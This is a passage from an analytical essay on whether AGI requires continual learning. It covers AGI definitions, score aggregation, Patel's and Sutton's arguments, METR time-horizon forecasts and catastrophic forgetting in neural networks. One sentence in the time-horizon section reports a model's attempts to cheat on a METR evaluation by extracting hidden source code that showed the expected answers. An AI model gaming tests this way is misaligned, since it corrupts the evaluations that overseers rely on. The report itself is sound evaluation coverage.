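The storage domain has three parts. Associative memory, worth 4%, is the ability to link previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name. Meaningful memory, worth 3%, is the ability to recall the gist of stories and events. Verbatim memory, also worth 3%, is exact recall. In a typical task, the tester gives the AI a new 3,000-word story and, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, asks about the plot and the characters' motives. Other tasks involve a phone number, a limerick, or a cipher that the AI must use when it hears the name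 again. Some test whether the AI still follows an instruction, such as always to use the Oxford comma, a week later without being prompted. For a list of 10 to 20 words, the AI must recall at least 90% of the list, and at least 90% of what it recalls must be right.

To keep a model from passing these tests with its context window, the tester must start a new session after presenting the material and turn off external tools, such as internet search. The instructions don't mention the notes that many chatbots save about their users, so a tester who counts those notes as part of the AI could reach a different score from one who counts them as an external tool. Hendrycks and colleagues leave graders some freedom of this kind and say that different people may reach different estimates.

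"A Definition of AGI" uses the term "capability contortions" for strengths that cover up weaknesses elsewhere, and its discussion of them suggests a low opinion of the notes. One contortion is the use of a huge context window in place of long-term storage. The paper objects that this is inefficient and expensive, can overload the model's attention, and will not scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Another is retrieval-augmented generation, which the paper says hides two weaknesses. The model can't reliably get at the knowledge in its own weights, and it has no lasting, updatable memory of its experiences. The paper suggests that a real solution might be a module that continually adjusts the weights, such as a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that developers can train without changing the original ones.

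Some of these objections are about performance and could be tested. For example, a week-long task would show whether long contexts fail on tasks of that length. The claim that retrieval is no substitute for "holistic, integrated memory" is harder to test, because a system that passed every storage task by retrieving notes would have the ability being measured, regardless of its method. On this point, the paper is less neutral about mechanism than DeepMind's.

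Learning counts in the reasoning domain as well as the storage domain. Adaptation is worth 1% there and is tested with a card-sorting task. The test-taker has to infer an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and then drop it when the rule changes without warning. GPT-5 scored zero on this too. The task tests learning within a session, so an AI could pass it without remembering anything the next day.

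### Necessary, or a tenth of the total

Imagine a system with full marks in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term storage. Its arithmetic mean is

(9 × 100 + 0)/10 = 90%

The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, and multiplying by zero gives zero:

(100 × 100 × ... × 100 × 0)^(1/10) = 0%

The same profile therefore scores 90% with the arithmetic mean and 0% with the geometric mean. The arithmetic mean lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another, whereas a zero in any domain makes the whole geometric mean zero. The geometric mean is less harsh once the system has a little of the missing ability. If storage rose from 0% to 10%, the arithmetic mean would rise to 91% and the geometric mean to 79%.

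Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean but still require storage, because they set AGI at 100%, which a system can reach only with full marks in everything. The two averages always agree at that threshold, so the choice between them affects only how close a system appears to be, or whether it qualifies under a lower threshold, such as 90%. They warn that an AI like the imaginary system above would suffer from a form of amnesia that severely limited its capabilities, and they recommend publishing the full profile alongside the total.

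Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the total should reflect the problem. His argument is that abilities depend on one another, and that the weakest part of a complex system often limits the whole. He uses a family of averages with an adjustable exponent, *p*. For ten scores *s*(1) to *s*(10):

*M*(*p*) = [(*s*(1)^*p* + *s*(2)^*p* + ... + *s*(10)^*p*)/10]^(1/*p*)

Setting *p* to 1 gives the arithmetic mean. As *p* approaches 0, *M*(*p*) approaches the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati averages *M*(*p*) over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%. The 58% he used for GPT-5 is one point higher than the figure in the table above.

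Fourati's exact numbers depend heavily on how he handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for storage, so its true geometric mean is zero, but Fourati reports 16% because he replaces each zero with a millionth of full marks. With a billionth instead, the figure would be about 8%. By his method, the imaginary system with nine perfect scores would get a geometric mean of 25%, and about 38% on his combined measure. Under any reasonable replacement value, improving the weakest domain still raises the geometric mean sharply. Fourati simulates a successor to GPT-5 that is identical except for a storage score of 30%. Its arithmetic mean is only three points higher, but its geometric mean is about 55% instead of 16%.

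As evidence that his measure is better, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, where versions of the model scored about 10% and 18%. This is weak support because percentages on different tests don't measure the same quantity, and ARC-AGI-2 does not test long-term memory. The appeal to human psychology is also limited. People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others, but this correlation among people doesn't show that a machine without durable memory must be poor at reasoning. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning and 0 for storage, which suggests that a machine can reason fairly well without durable memory.

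### Storage as a support for the other abilities

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Brett Reynolds (2025) starts from the same worry but reaches a different remedy. Reynolds compares general intelligence to a biological species, whose members continue to share many traits because of mechanisms such as reproduction and common ancestry. Philosophers call a group of properties held together by causal mechanisms a homeostatic property cluster, and its boundaries can be fuzzy. On this view, general intelligence is a set of abilities together with whatever keeps them working when conditions change. Long-term storage matters more than speed, because a slow system can still learn and reason over time, while a system that retains nothing can't build on its experience. Reynolds says that such a system is missing "something constitutive".

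Reynolds's proposed weights don't reflect this. His illustrative set is based largely on how strongly each ability correlates with general intelligence in people. Reasoning gets 14% and storage gets 7%, down from the 10% that Hendrycks and colleagues gave it. The imaginary system with no storage would therefore rise from 90% to 93%, and GPT-5 would rise from 57% to about 64%. Reynolds says the weights are a starting point and open to revision, but they show that human test data alone won't lead to the conclusion that storage is essential.

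Learning plays a larger part in the durability tests. To measure durable learning, an evaluator teaches the system a set of new facts, procedures and concepts, and checks straight away that it has learned them. The evaluator then tests it again after 24 hours, 72 hours and a week, each time in a fresh session without tools. The index is the average fraction of its original score that the system keeps. A system that scored 90% at first and then 72%, 63% and 45% would have kept 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 of its learning, for an index of about 0.67. Two other indices measure whether the system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses stays stable when conditions change, and whether it corrects its errors over repeated attempts. Reynolds combines the three with a geometric mean, so a system that was perfect on the other two but retained nothing would score near zero.

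He also gives a test to distinguish a legitimate aid from a contortion, which Hendrycks and colleagues did not. The evaluator runs the system with its aids intact, then with them damaged, then without them. In his hypothetical example, one system's retrieval score falls from 80% to 45% to 20%, and he concludes that the aid substituted for an ability the system lacked. Another system's score falls from 80% to 70% to 65%, so the aid extended an ability it already had. People use notebooks and calculators in the second way and can still function without them.

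This is a good test of how much a system depends on its aids, but less clearly a good test of general intelligence. Removing a language model's context window takes away much more than removing a notebook would, because the model can't read a long question without a context window. Reynolds has not run any of these tests, and his figures are illustrations. He also treats membership of the cluster as a matter of degree, so a system with almost no durable learning would be a very marginal case of general intelligence, which is a softer verdict than Voss's.

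### Definitions that leave learning out

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't require learning, memory or any other specific ability, so a frozen model would qualify if it did the work. The system also has to outperform humans at only "most" of the work. If a third of all valuable work required workers to learn on the job and remember what they learned, a system that could do none of that third might still qualify by outperforming humans at the rest.

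Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because narrow technology can also be valuable. They cite a report that OpenAI and Microsoft had considered defining AGI as an AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, and note that the iPhone has brought in billions without being generally intelligent. This is a fair objection to a profit target, but a weaker one to the definition in OpenAI's charter, because the iPhone does not outperform people at most kinds of work.

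An even less demanding definition requires only generality. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that "we got AGI when we started to have language". He and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that the language models of the time already qualified, since they could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. On this view, generality is separate from level of ability. The early language models were general despite not being very good, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow. The definition doesn't require learning after training, so under it the claim that AGI requires incremental learning is false.

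### What follows from a stipulation

The table shows what each definition implies about the first thesis, that no system without incremental learning is an AGI. "Lasting" means the system must keep what it learns.

| Definition | Must an AGI learn after its makers have finished it? | Must the learning be lasting? | Must the core model change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wang | Yes | Yes | Not specified |
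| *Artificial General Intelligence* (the book) | Yes | Not specified | Not specified |
| Chollet | Yes, and efficiently | No | No |
| *Real AGI* | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Legg and Hutter | Yes, for a high score | Yes, where an environment rewards it | No |
| Burnell and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Yes, for 100% | Yes, for 100% | No, but preferred |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if the work requires it | Only if the work requires it | No |
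| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | No | No | No |

The thesis is true by definition for Voss, Wang and *Real AGI*, because each of them includes continuing learning in the definition of AGI. The same is true for Hendrycks and colleagues if AGI means a score of 100%, and for Burnell and colleagues if it means matching people in all ten faculties. These last two definitions have a rationale that an opponent might accept, which is that people can learn and remember, and an AI with the breadth of human ability should be able to do what people can. That rationale supports requiring the ability to learn and remember, but not Voss's further requirement that the core model change, which almost nobody else in the table shares. Legg and Hutter require success across many environments, and the need to learn follows from that requirement rather than being stipulated.

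Stipulating a definition can settle how to use a word, which helps to catch people who switch between meanings. For example, a company might announce AGI under the charter's definition and let the public assume that the system can learn a new job as a person would.

A stipulated definition of AGI can't show that a model will fail at anything. Voss and an OpenAI executive could agree on every fact about a model, including which jobs it can do, how well, and for how long before it starts to lose track. They could still disagree about whether it is an AGI without either being wrong about the model. The definition also can't be used to predict what the model's successors will be able to do, so it doesn't support the second thesis, that systems of this kind are not on the path to AGI. To make the first thesis informative about machines, its defenders need to name things that competent people do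 and that no system could do without continuing to learn.

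## Why a general system might have to keep learning

There are two arguments that a general system might have to keep learning. The first is that the world may be too large and changeable for any system to learn in advance. The second is that people become good at a job mainly by doing it. Neither argument depends on how one defines AGI, and evidence could count against either.

### The world is too big to learn in advance

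Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, base their case on what they call the big world hypothesis. Sequoia Capital, which interviewed them in October 2026, summarises it as the claim that the world is massively more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. To show that a general system must keep learning, this argument needs four premises.

1. No system that acts in the world can represent all of it.

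Some versions of the big world hypothesis simply impose a limit on the agent, such as a fixed amount of memory. A reasonable objection to these versions is that systems keep getting bigger, and a big enough one could hold everything that matters. In *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) say that such limits can be ad hoc. They describe a setting that doesn't need them, because the agent is part of its environment, which constrains it whatever its capacity. To see why this might be, imagine a computer that holds a complete model of the world. Because the computer is in the world, the model would have to include the computer and everything stored in it, and still have room for the rest of the world. Adding memory doesn't help, because the model would have to include the new memory too.

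The premise is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish much on its own. A system could leave out nearly everything about the world and still be competent, as long as what it left out didn't affect its work. A plumber, for example, can fix a tap without knowing where every molecule of water is.

2. A system that has to leave things out does best by fitting what it knows to its current situation.

Lewandowski and colleagues describe how agents with limited capacity make the best use of that capacity by continually adapting instead of settling on a fixed solution. A sales rep who visits ten towns and has room for only one page of notes is in a similar position. If she writes a single page to cover all ten, she can fit only a few lines about each. She will do better to rewrite the page whenever she arrives in a new town, even if the towns never change.

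But the advantage shrinks as the notebook grows. A rep with ten pages could write one page for each town and never revise them. Language models can store far more than ten pages, so this premise is weaker for them than for a small system with a varied job.

3. The situation changes in ways that nobody can foresee, so fixed knowledge becomes less accurate.

Competent work depends partly on knowledge that goes out of date, such as prices, regulations, software and the habits of particular colleagues. A tax adviser who had learned nothing since 2023 would be making expensive mistakes by now. Much other knowledge lasts. Multiplication tables and French grammar will be much the same in ten years, so a system that has learned them need not learn them again.

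4. Occasional retraining by the developer can't keep up with these changes.

Without this premise, the argument shows only that somebody has to update the system now and then, which language model developers already do by releasing new versions. Whether the premise is true depends on how fast things change and how often the developer retrains the system.

### A drifting price

Suppose a system has to keep track of the market price of some part. Each day the price moves up or down by a random amount that averages zero and has a variance of 1. (The variance is the average squared size of the move, so a typical move is about one dollar.) The moves are independent of one another, which makes the price a random walk. Nobody sees the true price. The system gets one quotation a day, which is off by a random error with a variance of 4, or typically about two dollars. If *x*(*t*) is the true price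 on day *t* and *y*(*t*) is the quotation, then:

*x*(*t*) = *x*(*t* − 1) + *w*(*t*), where *w* has variance 1

*y*(*t*) = *x*(*t*) + *v*(*t*), where *v* has variance 4

Three systems all know the exact price on day 0. The first is frozen, so it keeps giving that price. After *t* days its error is the sum of the daily moves since day 0, *w*(1) + *w*(2) + ... + *w*(*t*). Squaring this sum gives the square of each move plus products of different moves. The products average zero because the moves are independent, and each square averages 1, so the expected squared error is *t*. After a year it is 365, and the system is typically wrong by about 19 dollars.

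The developer of the second system resets it to the exact price every 30 days. Its expected squared error climbs from 0 to 30 between resets, so it averages about 15.

The third system learns every day. It compares the quotation with its current estimate, *m*, and moves the estimate 40% of the way towards the quotation:

*m*(*t*) = *m*(*t* − 1) + 0.4 × [*y*(*t*) − *m*(*t* − 1)]

Write *e*(*t*) for its error, *x*(*t*) − *m*(*t*). Substituting the equations above gives:

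*e*(*t*) = 0.6 × [*e*(*t* − 1) + *w*(*t*)] − 0.4 × *v*(*t*)

In words, the correction removes 40% of yesterday's error and today's move, but lets in 40% of the error in the quotation. These three sources of error are independent, so their variances add once each has been multiplied by the square of its coefficient. If *P*(*t*) is the expected squared error:

*P*(*t*) = 0.36 × [*P*(*t* − 1) + 1] + 0.16 × 4 = 0.36 × *P*(*t* − 1) + 1

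Starting from zero, this gives 1, then 1.36, then about 1.49. It settles where *P* = 0.36*P* + 1, so *P* is 1/0.64, or about 1.6. The system is then typically wrong by about $1.25.

The step size of 0.4 is close to the best value, about 0.39. A step of 1 would copy each quotation, including its error, and the expected squared error would be 4. A step of 0.05 would filter out most of the noise but follow the price so slowly that the expected squared error would settle at about 9.4.

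The daily learner's advantage over a retrained system depends on how often the developer retrains:

| How the system is updated | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Never, over the first year | About 183 |
| Exact reset every 90 days | About 45 |
| Exact reset every 30 days | About 15 |
| Exact reset every 7 days | About 3.5 |
| Exact reset every 3 days | About 1.5 |
| Daily correction from noisy quotations | About 1.6 |

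A retrained system gets steadily better as the resets become more frequent, with no point in this table at which it stops being competent. With resets every three days, it matches the system that learns daily. The comparison favors retraining, because the resets are exact while the daily learner sees only noisy quotations. If the developer had only the same quotations, the system reset monthly would average about 17, and no schedule could do noticeably better than 1.6.

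The rate of change matters just as much. If the price typically moved by ten cents a day instead of a dollar, a system reset to the exact price each month and then frozen would have an average squared error of 0.15, lower than the roughly 0.2 from the best possible daily correction. A developer who retrains every few months may therefore do well with tax law that changes once a year, but badly with a company's stock levels.

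Sutton would probably not treat this as a matter of degree. He told Sequoia Capital that "all learning is continual" and is not a special phase, and that the field is weird for needing the word "continual" at all. That may well be true of animals, but it doesn't give us a reason to expect a machine with frequent enough updates to fail.

The example also doesn't support Voss's requirement that the core model change. The daily learner follows one fixed rule, and only its estimate changes. A frozen language model could apply the same rule to quotations in its context window. It wouldn't need many, because the last ten account for more than 99% of the weight the estimate gives to quotations. A real job involves thousands of changing quantities that affect one another, and the best rule for tracking them may itself change, so a fixed rule might do much worse there. But the big world argument directly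 supports only the claim that a competent system has to keep taking in new information.

### People learn jobs by doing them

The second argument is mainly associated with Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that in a popular June 2025 essay he called language models' lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem" and a bottleneck that nobody would remove within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever agreed with him on the podcast several months later. Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and now runs another AI company, Safe Superintelligence, so he knows these systems well and also has a stake in which approach wins. In June 2026, Patel set out a fuller case, based on three premises, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*.

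1. People become competent at most jobs by doing them.

Patel repeats the common rule of thumb that new employees aren't net productive for six months or more. A model that has read every accounting textbook and can go through a firm's entire archive in an hour might need much less time than a person. But the archive will leave things out, perhaps that one client always pays late in August, or that the finance director says "fine" when she means "no". A new accountant picks up this knowledge, which Patel calls tacit, by working there.

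2. Developers can't supply this competence in advance.

AI companies train models by reinforcement learning on millions of tasks that a program can check, hoping that general problem-solving skill will result. Patel objects that for this to work, the tasks also have to be "grindable", meaning that a developer can run them over and over from the same starting point. In coding, for example, a thousand copies of a model can each try to add the same feature to identical copies of a program, and the training can then reinforce whatever the successful copies did. The repeated attempts make up for how little models learn from each example during training, which Patel roughly estimates at a millionth of what a person learns.

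Patel's evidence is that models have been slow to learn to operate ordinary websites and office software. It's easy to check whether an order went through, but Amazon would notice and block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Developers can build imitations of such sites, but this currently takes a lot of work. Patel expects it to get easier as models become able to build the imitations themselves. He also acknowledges other reasons for the slow progress, such as a shortage of good visual training data.

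For other skills, nobody knows how to build a simulation. Patel's examples include starting a business, winning court cases and helping a candidate win an election. The result may take months or years to arrive, and nobody can rerun the campaign with one speech changed. Suppose that calling a certain witness first raises a lawyer's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, and that she tries to discover this by counting wins. With *n* cases tried each way, chance alone would typically throw the comparison off by √(0.5/*n*). For the real difference of 0.05 to be twice that size, *n* has to be 800. A program could get through the resulting 1,600 cases in an afternoon if anyone could simulate a jury, but the lawyer would need 80 years at 20 cases a year.

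Human lawyers instead learn by noticing that a juror has stopped listening, or from a colleague who explains why they lost. Patel concludes that AI systems will also have to learn from small amounts of messy real-world experience. The big world hypothesis supports this conclusion, since a simulator also leaves out most of the world. Sutton and Javed call training on synthetic data "a big mistake".

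This part of the argument is good, but it supports only the condition that a system learn from little experience, which a system could meet without retaining what it learns. The companies' bet also includes the hope that enough training on replayable tasks will produce that ability, which Patel calls an open empirical question. He has doubts because Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes Claude, told him that models may degrade when they handle longer contexts than they trained on. Patel takes this as a hint that skill on short tasks won't carry over to long ones, though he says he may be reading too much into it. He probably is, because coping with a longer text is a different problem from applying a skill in a new field.

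Newer evidence bears more directly on the bet. In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an update on public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, METR included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that skill at checkable tasks has carried over only partly to tasks that need judgment. They don't show that experience on the job is what the models lack. METR's staff know what their organisation wants from a test partly because they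 have worked there, and a clever outsider might also have failed.

3. A system that can't keep what it learns at work won't reach this competence.

The usual reply is that a system might not need to retain anything between sessions if a single session were long enough. Patel describes the optimists' version, in which perhaps six months of experience could fit into the context window. Whether learning in context can replace retaining what was learned is a separate and difficult question.

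Patel also argues that it is wasteful for models not to learn from use. He estimates that 30% to 50% of an AI company's compute goes to running models for users, and says this does practically nothing to improve them. Yet the most valuable information, such as what people want from a model and what mistakes it makes in real organisations, only becomes available when the model is in use. Patel compares the model to a brilliant student who gets more and more case studies but is never allowed to do an internship.

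A system that could use this experience would improve faster than one that couldn't, but that doesn't show that lasting learning is necessary. A developer can also recover some of the experience, after a delay, by training the next version on records of how people used the last one. In *Teaching AI to learn*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says that language models would be transformational even if they stayed at roughly their current level and never learned continually. Even if he is right, Patel could still be right about jobs, because a technology can transform an economy without being able to do everyone's work.

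### Whether longer tasks make it unnecessary

Models have been completing longer and longer tasks without any lasting learning, and if this continues, they may not need it. To track this trend, METR records how long skilled people take to do each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. In May 2026, METR put this at "at least 16 hours" for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

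Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. If the horizon is now *h* hours and doubles every *d* months, the time it needs to reach 1,000 hours is:

months = *d* × log₂(1,000/*h*)

Starting from 16 hours, this takes six doublings, or about two years if each takes four months. Four months is reasonable because METR (2026) estimated in January that horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023.

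Later figures give a similar date. In an article about METR's November update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) repeats a secondhand claim from The Information that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a work week, with a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months. The required success rate could also be set above 50%, because few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their projects. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports that Claude Mythos Preview succeeds 80% of the time on 4-hour tasks.

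| Starting point | Horizon | Doublings to 1,000 hours | Doubling time | Months needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, 50% success | 16 hours | 6.0 | 4 months | 24 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 80% success | 4 hours | 8.0 | 4 months | 32 |
| GPT-6 Astra, 50% success | 40 hours | 4.6 | 3.6 months | 17 |

On these assumptions, models with frozen weights could do six-month tasks sometime between early 2028 and early 2029. Patel may now expect faster progress than he did. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, counts him among the people who shortened their timelines after METR reported on AI-assisted research inside Anthropic.

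The time horizon estimates are uncertain. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that values above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks METR used before its November update, which added much longer ones. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to cheat, which included extracting hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

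Mistakes about the current horizon don't change the forecast much, though. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that errors in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast by about five months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

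The larger risk is that the trend won't continue. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that multiplying the time a task takes a human by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Outside that range, each doubling adds a roughly constant amount of difficulty. Recent progress was therefore not an illusion caused by the easy stretch, but no one has checked the relationship on tasks anywhere near 1,000 hours long.

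Even if the forecast is right, it concerns a slightly different question from Patel's, because METR designs its tasks to need little knowledge of any particular workplace. The tasks are self-contained and clearly specified, and a program can mark the results. METR says that a two-hour task is best thought of as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and that someone familiar with the project might be faster. The time horizon therefore measures how much a system can do in the position of someone on their first day at work, whereas Patel is interested in what people can do after six months.

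A very long task does require some learning along the way. METR's example is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. A model that succeeded at a 1,000-hour task like this would have to learn a lot during it and use what it learned, which would be real evidence against Patel. But METR doesn't test whether anything carries over to the next task. It runs each model six times on every task, and the runs are independent. An accountant who has spent six months auditing a client does the second audit faster and better. Unless it had kept notes, a model could begin the second audit knowing no more about the client than it did before the first. METR also says that a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a 1,000-hour task, but much of what people learn in their first six months comes from a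 series of small jobs like these.

AI agents have done much worse on real workplace tasks than on METR's. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of its own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The length of task they could complete half the time was therefore probably between two and three hours, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. In November, the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

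Naam argues from such data that the popular charts are badly misleading. He calculates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, and that estimates based on METR's measure are 41 and 33 times as long. He extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of AI ability, so the exact ratios don't mean much. He also mentions an estimate that an expert in a field can be up to ten times as fast as the generally skilled programmers who set METR's times. A tenfold difference would leave a three- or fourfold gap to be explained by everything else that makes real work harder. It is also a rough indication of how much familiarity with a field is worth, which helps Patel's case.

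It is less clear that a lack of lasting learning causes the remaining failures. Real tasks are often ambiguous, some may be impossible, and the tools that agents use can break, as Naam acknowledges. METR has also found that models do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two- to four-hour tasks from 23% to 46% between March and October, while companies were still running models with frozen weights. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run OpenAI's models. Monitoring a training run presumably also takes some knowledge of how OpenAI does things, so a lack of that knowledge is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

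## Why training a finished network damages it, and the attempted repairs

When a finished network is trained only on new material, it tends to get worse at what it could already do, sometimes disastrously. This is a problem for continued training, the obvious remedy if language models fail at some jobs because they keep nothing from one task to the next. A developer can unfreeze the weights at any time and train the model on more text using the same procedure as before.

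### How new training overwrites old abilities

A network with two weights is enough to show why. Suppose it estimates café bills by multiplying the number of coffees by one weight and the number of cakes by the other, and adding the results. Both weights start at zero, and the first bill it trains on is $10 for one coffee and three cakes. If the loss is half the squared error and the learning rate is 0.1, each step changes a weight by 0.1 × the shortfall in dollars × the number of the matching item on the bill. The network first predicts $0, which is $10 short, so one step adds 1 to the coffee weight and 3 to the cake weight. It now correctly predicts 1 + (3 × 3) = $10, although the café charges $4 for a coffee and $2 for a cake.

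The second bill is also $10, for two coffees and one cake. The network predicts $5, and training on this bill alone has the following effect:

| Steps on the new bill | Coffee weight | Cake weight | Prediction for new bill | Prediction for old bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.5 | $7.50 | $12.50 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 3.75 | $8.75 | $13.75 |
| Many | 3 | 4 | $10.00 | $15.00 |

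The network has learned the new bill but is now wrong about the old one by $5, because both bills depend on the same two weights and any change made for one affects the other. The loss measures only the error on the new bill, so training continues even as the error on the old one grows. Weights of 4 and 2 would fit both bills, but nothing in the procedure makes it find those values.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed in 1989 how severe this can be. They trained a network on the 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 6 + 1, until it got them all right, then on the 17 that include a two. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, reports that its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training, to 1% after ten, and to zero by the fifteenth. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the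 first, but gradually. Some animals may forget more than people do. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and when retrained on the 40-second delay learned it no faster than they had the first time.

Sharing weights also makes networks useful, because a network that has learned the price of a coffee from one bill can apply it to others. Giving every fact its own weights would prevent interference but also most generalisation. Researchers call the general problem the stability–plasticity dilemma. *Continual lifelong learning with neural networks* (Parisi, Kemker and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the question of how far a system should adapt to new knowledge and how it can do so without losing the old. A learning rate of zero would make the café network perfectly stable but unable to learn another price.

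Larger models have the same problem. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which fine-tuning language models on a series of tasks damaged their knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension, and did more damage as the models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights. But the survey also cites evidence that a model may stop applying its knowledge to a task without losing the knowledge itself, and that freezing the network's lower layers largely prevents this. French had reported something similar in the small networks of the 1990s, which could sometimes relearn "forgotten" material very quickly.

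### Networks that stop learning

A network that trains for long enough on changing data can also lose its ability to learn anything new. This fault, called loss of plasticity, is separate from forgetting and would be a problem even if the network didn't need to keep its old abilities.

The main evidence comes from *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, by Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton (2024). They made a long series of tasks from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell two kinds of thing apart, such as cats and houses. For each one, the network trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times. Because the tasks didn't get harder on average, a falling score would mean that the network was learning less well. On early tasks it classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task, it did about as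 well as, or worse than, a linear network, a much simpler kind with no hidden layers.

The same thing happened in other settings. A simulated ant-like robot improved at walking for about 3 million training steps, then got worse. After 20 million steps it was failing every time, although its surroundings had not changed. Inside the networks, many units (the small calculators that the weights connect) had gone dormant, producing almost no output for any input. Others had become near-copies of one another.

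The remedy that Dohare and colleagues propose, continual backpropagation, is ordinary backpropagation plus a slow replacement of units that contribute little. The program keeps a running score for each unit:

new score = 0.99 × old score + 0.01 × |the unit's output| × the sum of the sizes of its outgoing weights

The method periodically resets the unit with the lowest score, giving it new random incoming weights and setting its outgoing weights to zero so that the new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. It then protects the new unit from replacement for a while, because the zero outgoing weights would otherwise make it the next to be replaced. In one experiment, the method replaced about one unit in the last layer every 200 updates. Networks trained this way kept learning in all of the main tests, though in the robot tests they also needed a mild penalty on large weights.

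The paper concludes that gradient descent is not enough and that lasting learning needs a random component. Its own results are less clear-cut, since a non-random penalty on large weights kept the ImageNet network improving for at least 5,000 tasks. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) also gives theoretical and experimental evidence that deep networks without nonlinear steps don't lose plasticity, which suggests that the loss comes from how nonlinear networks respond to gradient training rather than from gradient training itself. Removing the nonlinear steps is no solution, because a network needs them to represent anything complicated.

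Nobody knows how much plasticity loss matters for language models. Dohare and colleagues say that a systematic study would cost too much, and that the loss may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. It is therefore a greater worry for a model that learns every day for years than for one that a developer updates only twice.

### Ways to limit forgetting

The simplest way to prevent forgetting is to mix old data in with the new, which researchers call replay. If the café network trains on both bills at every step, it learns the true prices. Getting both bills right to within a cent takes 28 steps, compared with 9 for the new bill alone, and each step takes twice the work. Replay also works on real language models. Hou and colleagues cite an experiment in which models with 405 million and 10 billion weights learned from a large body of new text with almost no loss on the old. The developers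 raised the learning rate again at the start and mixed in a small amount of the original training data.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, object that a model with more experience has more to rehearse, so replay takes steadily more computation. They add that language models now go through many rounds of training, each with its own data to preserve. The objection is fair for a system that learns for years. But replay need not include everything, and a small sample was enough for a single large update in the 10-billion-weight experiment.

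Another approach keeps no old data but makes important weights harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, call their version elastic weight consolidation. After the network has learned task A, it trains on task B with this loss:

*L* = *L*(B) + the sum, over every weight *i*, of (λ/2) × *F*(*i*) × [*w*(*i*) − *w*(A, *i*)]²

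*L*(B) is the ordinary loss on the new task, and *w*(A, *i*) is the value of weight *i* at the end of task A. *F*(*i*) is the weight's importance to task A, roughly how sharply the loss on task A would rise if the weight moved. The number λ sets how much the old task matters compared with the new one. The effect is like a spring pulling each weight toward its old value, with stiffer springs for the weights that matter more.

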